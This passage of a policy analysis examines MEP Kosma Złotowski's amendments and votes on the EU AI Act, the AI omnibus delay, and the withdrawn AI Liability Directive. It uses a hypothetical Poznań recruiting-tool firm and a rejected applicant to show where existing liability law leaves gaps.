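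The right to an explanation he proposed was also demanding. Companies would have had to include the explanation with the decision, set out the personal data behind it and describe any inferences in plain language. If the explanation was missing and the person asked for it, the company would have had seven days to say how it had assessed the request. An employer with 400 job applicants could have owed nearly 400 explanations. The law gives people a similar right, but they have to ask for the explanation.

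He also proposed requiring public authorities to register each use of an AI system before it began, even if the system was not high-risk. The law requires this only for high-risk systems.

His proposal on human rights impact assessments, by contrast, would have changed almost nothing, because it provided only that users "may" carry one out, which they could do anyway. It listed what such an assessment must contain and how often to repeat it. The adopted law makes an assessment compulsory for public bodies and for some private users, including lenders that score customers' credit.

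### Sandboxes and the relief in the final law

Złotowski amended two paragraphs of the draft's article on sandboxes. Parltrack's copies of both amendments match the Commission's wording. The site does not mark deletions, so he must have cut something, but the copies don't show what. He did not add anything to either paragraph, such as free places for small firms or a duty on governments to open a sandbox.

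The adopted law has both. Each country must set up at least one sandbox, as the Future of Life Institute's *Measures in Support of Innovation* sets out, and small firms generally get free, priority access. The law also gives SMEs a simpler technical documentation form and sets their assessment fees in proportion to their size. The 2024 text offered a simplified quality-management system only to firms with fewer than ten staff, which left out the twenty-person company in Poznań. This was a serious gap because quality management is the largest cost in the CEPS study. The Commission's omnibus proposal opened the simplified system to all SMEs.

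Governments had until August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In Poland, the government's draft AI law gave the job to a new supervisory body, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence. If the Polish sandbox opens on the last permitted day, the Poznań firm will have four months to test its tool there before the high-risk duties begin.

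### The omnibus

Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, also simplifies documentation for small firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It extends some SME relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff. Companies now have to take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The omnibus also adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

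The Poznań firm's duties remain much the same, but it gains sixteen months, during which the missing standards may appear. A competitor that has already paid to comply has less reason to welcome the delay. PISM attributes the package partly to pressure from the United States and American technology companies, which also benefit from later deadlines.

Złotowski voted for Parliament's negotiating position on 26 March 2026, as the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) show. In the June debate on the deal that followed, Müller said that Złotowski's group, the ECR, would abstain because the text did not go far enough in simplifying the rules and supporting AI development, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ECR had tabled its own amendments, but Parliament did not vote on them. In the final vote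 on 16 June, 62 ECR members abstained and 13 voted in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. These group totals do not show how Złotowski voted or whether he took part.

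## Why did he ask Parliament to reject the AI Liability Directive?

The AI Act sets rules that companies must follow before anyone is harmed, and regulators can fine those that break them. The fines don't go to victims, who have to sue for compensation, usually under national law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier to win. In January 2025 Złotowski, who was drafting IMCO's opinion on the directive, asked Parliament to reject it. He thought the EU should first see how two other new laws worked, and he expected the directive to hurt business.

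### What the directive would have done

A person who sues over someone else's fault normally has to prove the fault, the damage and the link between them. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) identifies the link as the main difficulty with AI, because an outsider can rarely show that a particular mistake by a company led to a particular output. The Commission kept all three requirements and proposed two ways to help claimants meet them.

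One was disclosure. Under the proposal, someone who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed her could ask its provider or user for the relevant evidence. If they refused, she could ask a court to order them to hand it over, even before suing. She needed enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume a breach of the duty in question unless the defendant proved otherwise.

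The other was a presumption about cause. If the claimant established fault, and that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would presume that it had. The defendant could rebut this presumption, and the claimant still had to prove that the output had caused her loss. The presumption covered all AI systems, as EU Law Analysis (2023) notes, while disclosure covered only high-risk ones. For systems that were not high-risk, however, the court first had to find that proving the link between the fault and the output would be excessively difficult.

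The proposal was paired with a revised Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but only for certain losses. EU Reporter's *New liability rules for victims to seek compensation for damages* (2024) lists these as personal injury, property damage and damage to data. The AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants seeking compensation from anyone at fault, for any loss that national law recognises. Companies could have used it too, whereas the Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals. For example, a bakery might have benefited if it was wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty automated credit model.

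### His reasons for rejection

Złotowski's draft opinion called the directive "premature and unnecessary". *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* (Werner, 2025) gives the fullest account of his reasoning. The AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive had only just become law, and neither applied in full. He argued that national law already let people claim for harm caused by AI, that the Commission's impact assessment relied on hypothetical cases, and that the directive would expose companies, especially small ones, to more litigation. He wanted the EU to collect evidence from the two new laws before deciding whether to add a third.

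He was right about the timing. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025), so in January 2025 nobody could know how it would work. Złotowski had some part in that deadline, since his amendments to the directive appear to have asked for the two years' preparation that the final text gives, instead of the one year the Commission proposed.

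Waiting would answer only some of the questions, though. Lawsuits under the Product Liability Directive will provide little evidence about losses that it does not cover. Claimants would have asked courts for documents produced under the AI Act's high-risk duties, but those duties now start only in December 2027, after a delay that Złotowski voted to negotiate.

His complaint about hypothetical cases also has some merit. The Commission predicted that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, a very precise estimate given that hardly anyone had yet brought the kind of lawsuit it covered. The Commission also conceded that the AI products most likely to justify stricter liability were "not yet widely available on the market". But the shortage of court cases does not show that the existing rules work, because victims may be unable to get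 the evidence they need to sue.

The opinion also cited slow adoption. Only 8% of EU businesses used AI in 2023, 0.4 percentage points more than in 2021, against a target of 75% by 2030. The directive can't have caused this, as it never became law. Fear of it might have put some firms off, but so might the uncertainty it was meant to reduce. In a 2020 survey cited by the Commission, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, the most for any external obstacle. The figure does not separate firms that feared unclear rules from those that only feared having to pay.

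Litigation funding was a more specific worry. Investors may pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the compensation, and the directive would have allowed organisations to sue on behalf of many victims at once. A twenty-person company can lose a lot of money on a case that it eventually wins. The plausibility test and the limits on disclosure would have stopped some weak claims, but probably not all. Still, small firms did not all side with Złotowski. In the Commission's consultation, businesses, particularly SMEs, supported easing the burden of proof more than they supported strict liability. The consultation received only 233 responses from all sources, so this is weak evidence at most.

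His weakest argument was that nobody could tell which technologies the directive covered while the Commission's guidelines on the term "AI system" were pending. The AI Act already defined the term, the directive would have used that definition, and the Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, three months before the committee voted.

### From the draft to the withdrawal

IMCO first discussed the draft on 28 January 2025. Złotowski told the committee that new legislation "will be detrimental to business", according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Svenja Hahn, the German liberal whose research amendment had resembled his, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary". She said many of the people she had consulted wanted it withdrawn because they knew of no case that existing law did not cover. The Social Democrats and the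 Left supported the directive as an extension of consumers' rights.

Axel Voss, rapporteur for the lead committee, JURI, argued that the directive would harmonise European rules. Europe had "27 different liability laws", he said, and combining them need not burden companies. This was a good answer to Złotowski, who had himself counted uniform rules among the reasons to regulate, but it overstated what the directive would do. The directive would have harmonised some rules of evidence and left each country to define fault, decide which losses count and calculate compensation. Countries could also have kept rules more favourable to claimants. A company selling across the EU would still have faced 27 liability laws, with a few more provisions in common. Voss said that he would consider dropping the text if it added no value.

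Two weeks later, on 11 February, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Złotowski welcomed this in committee on 18 February, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. But the political groups' coordinators in IMCO voted that day to keep working on the proposal, Kroet (2025) reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*. Złotowski therefore had to continue drafting an opinion on it.

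The February debate also split the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament. Voss had called the Commission's plan a "strategic mistake". His party colleague Andreas Schwab preferred to concentrate on the AI Act and revisit the question in two years, which would be early 2027, before the high-risk duties begin. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the proposal was meant to protect small firms as well as people, not to "bully companies".

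Złotowski still strongly opposed keeping the proposal at the next debate, on 18 March, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*. On 20 May the committee adopted his opinion by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The adopted version kept his main arguments and warned of "predatory litigation", according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion* (2025).

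JURI was free to ignore the opinion, but it never had to decide whether to follow it. Voss had planned a committee vote for January 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, but the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* (2025) reports that on 3 December JURI rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court. The Commission said it withdrew the directive because governments were unlikely to agree on it. It had announced its plan to do so three months before IMCO voted, so there is little sign that Złotowski brought about the result he wanted.

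Other critics thought the directive too weak. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study requested by JURI, recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Its table of contents lists inefficiency, inadequate protection and "unnecessary harmonization of tort law" among the problems it discusses. Under strict liability, a company could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* explains. The parties would have less to argue about in court, and special rules on disclosure would be unnecessary.

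Złotowski could have quoted Bertolini's criticisms of the directive, but Bertolini's remedy, strict liability, would hardly have helped his case. Strict liability might make a small company's risk easier to insure, because the insurer would not have to guess how a court would judge fault. But it would also make the company pay in cases it could have won under the directive.

### A rejected applicant goes to court

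Whether existing law is enough depends on the harm. If AI software in an industrial press fails and the press crushes a worker's hand, the Product Liability Directive should serve him well, since he needs to prove a defect but not fault. The applicant who came 380th out of 400 in the Poznań firm's ranking would have a harder case if she suspected that the tool marks down older women.

The Product Liability Directive will almost certainly not help her. She has lost the chance of a salary and, if she is right, suffered discrimination, but according to a recital, neither financial loss alone nor discrimination is enough to trigger liability. She might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but she would have to show that a defect in the tool caused it.

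Hahn and Złotowski have a point here, because equality law offers her more. If she sues the employer and presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. This rule is stronger than anything in the withdrawn directive, but the facts are hard for her to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave Galina Meister, a rejected applicant, no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else. A judge could, however, count a complete refusal to disclose anything against the employer. Under the AI Act she can ask the employer what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the answer need not tell her how the tool scored other women of her age.

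She could also sue the Poznań firm. She has no contract with it, so under general national law she would have to prove that the firm was at fault, for example by never checking its training data for bias, and that this fault lowered her score. The best evidence is in the technical documentation, which the firm must show to regulators but not to her.

The withdrawn directive was meant to close this gap. A court could have ordered the firm to produce its bias checks, because the tool is high-risk. Under Złotowski's 2022 exemption for recommendations, the tool would not have been high-risk, and she could not have used the disclosure rule. If the documents showed that the firm had breached its duties on training data, and the breach had probably affected the ranking, the court would have presumed that it did. The firm could have rebutted that presumption by correcting the data, running her CV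 again and showing that she still ranked near the bottom.

Even then she might have lost, because she would still have had to prove that the low ranking harmed her, which is difficult when 400 people want one job. In a 2022 press release, reproduced in VLAIO's *New liability rules on products and AI to protect consumers*, the Commission promised easier compensation for people who suffer discrimination in recruitment involving AI. Yet a recital in the proposal excluded cases where a person made the assessment and the AI only gave advice. The applicant could argue that nobody assessed her, because the recruiter never opened her CV. An applicant ranked fifteenth, whose CV the recruiter read and rejected, would probably have fallen outside the directive.

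So the directive would have helped fewer job applicants than its supporters suggested. But when Złotowski said that national law already lets people claim, he overlooked that an applicant who sues has little chance of getting the evidence.

### Did he change his mind?

In 2020, when Parliament was preparing its first recommendations on AI liability, Złotowski wanted more liability. Voss (2020), in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation capped at €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage. Voss said that the rise of AI did not require a complete revision of liability law.

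Złotowski reversed that last statement. In his version, the rise of AI did create a need to revise the rules, and a few specific adjustments would "not be enough", according to Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)*. He added lost data to the damage that operators must pay for. He wanted to stop producers from excluding their liability by contract, even in deals with other businesses. He also appears to have deleted a remark that most AI systems do trivial tasks without any risk to society.

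He replaced the €10 million maximum with "not less than" €10 million. He probably meant that any ceiling on compensation must be at least that high. One of his later amendments to the Product Liability Directive uses a similar formula, letting governments cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries at no less than €70 million. Read literally, though, his change to the maximum would have made a small cleaning contractor owe at least €10 million if its machine broke somebody's wrist, because Voss's list of high-risk systems included autonomous street cleaners.

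By the time Parliament took up that directive, which the Commission had proposed alongside the AI Liability Directive, he was mostly arguing the other way. Parltrack's *Activities of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2022/0302(COD)* reproduces the 61 amendments he tabled. One would have excluded standalone software, which is sold by itself rather than as part of another product, as the CV tool is. Another would have exempted software from microenterprises, broadly firms with fewer than ten staff, for five years after its release, provided that consumers were told. A customer injured by such software in its fourth year would have had no claim under the directive.

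He wanted to remove psychological harm and lost data from the damage that manufacturers must pay for, although he had added lost data to Voss's text himself. He deleted the recital explaining why companies should not be able to limit their liability by contract. His proposals would also have stopped courts from ordering a defendant to reveal source code, and from presuming a product defective because the defendant withheld evidence. However, he proposed one stricter rule, that any product that breaks mandatory cybersecurity requirements on safety should automatically count as defective.

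Most of Złotowski's requests failed. The adopted Product Liability Directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024). It covers standalone software, psychological harm and lost data. It does exclude free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, as he had asked.

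Two years later he cited this directive as a reason not to adopt another. Someone who opposed one liability law can consistently argue, once it has passed, that one is enough. But he is less convincing when he vouches for how well the directive protects people, because it would hardly have applied to AI software without the parts he tried to remove. From the product liability amendments onwards, he seems to have consistently preferred less liability.

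The 2020 amendments don't fit that pattern. Voss's high-risk list may be part of the reason. It consisted of drones, self-driving vehicles, traffic systems and robots, which can injure passers-by and which few small software firms operate. That could explain the €10 million, but not Złotowski's reversals on lost data and contracts, neither of which he appears to have explained in public.
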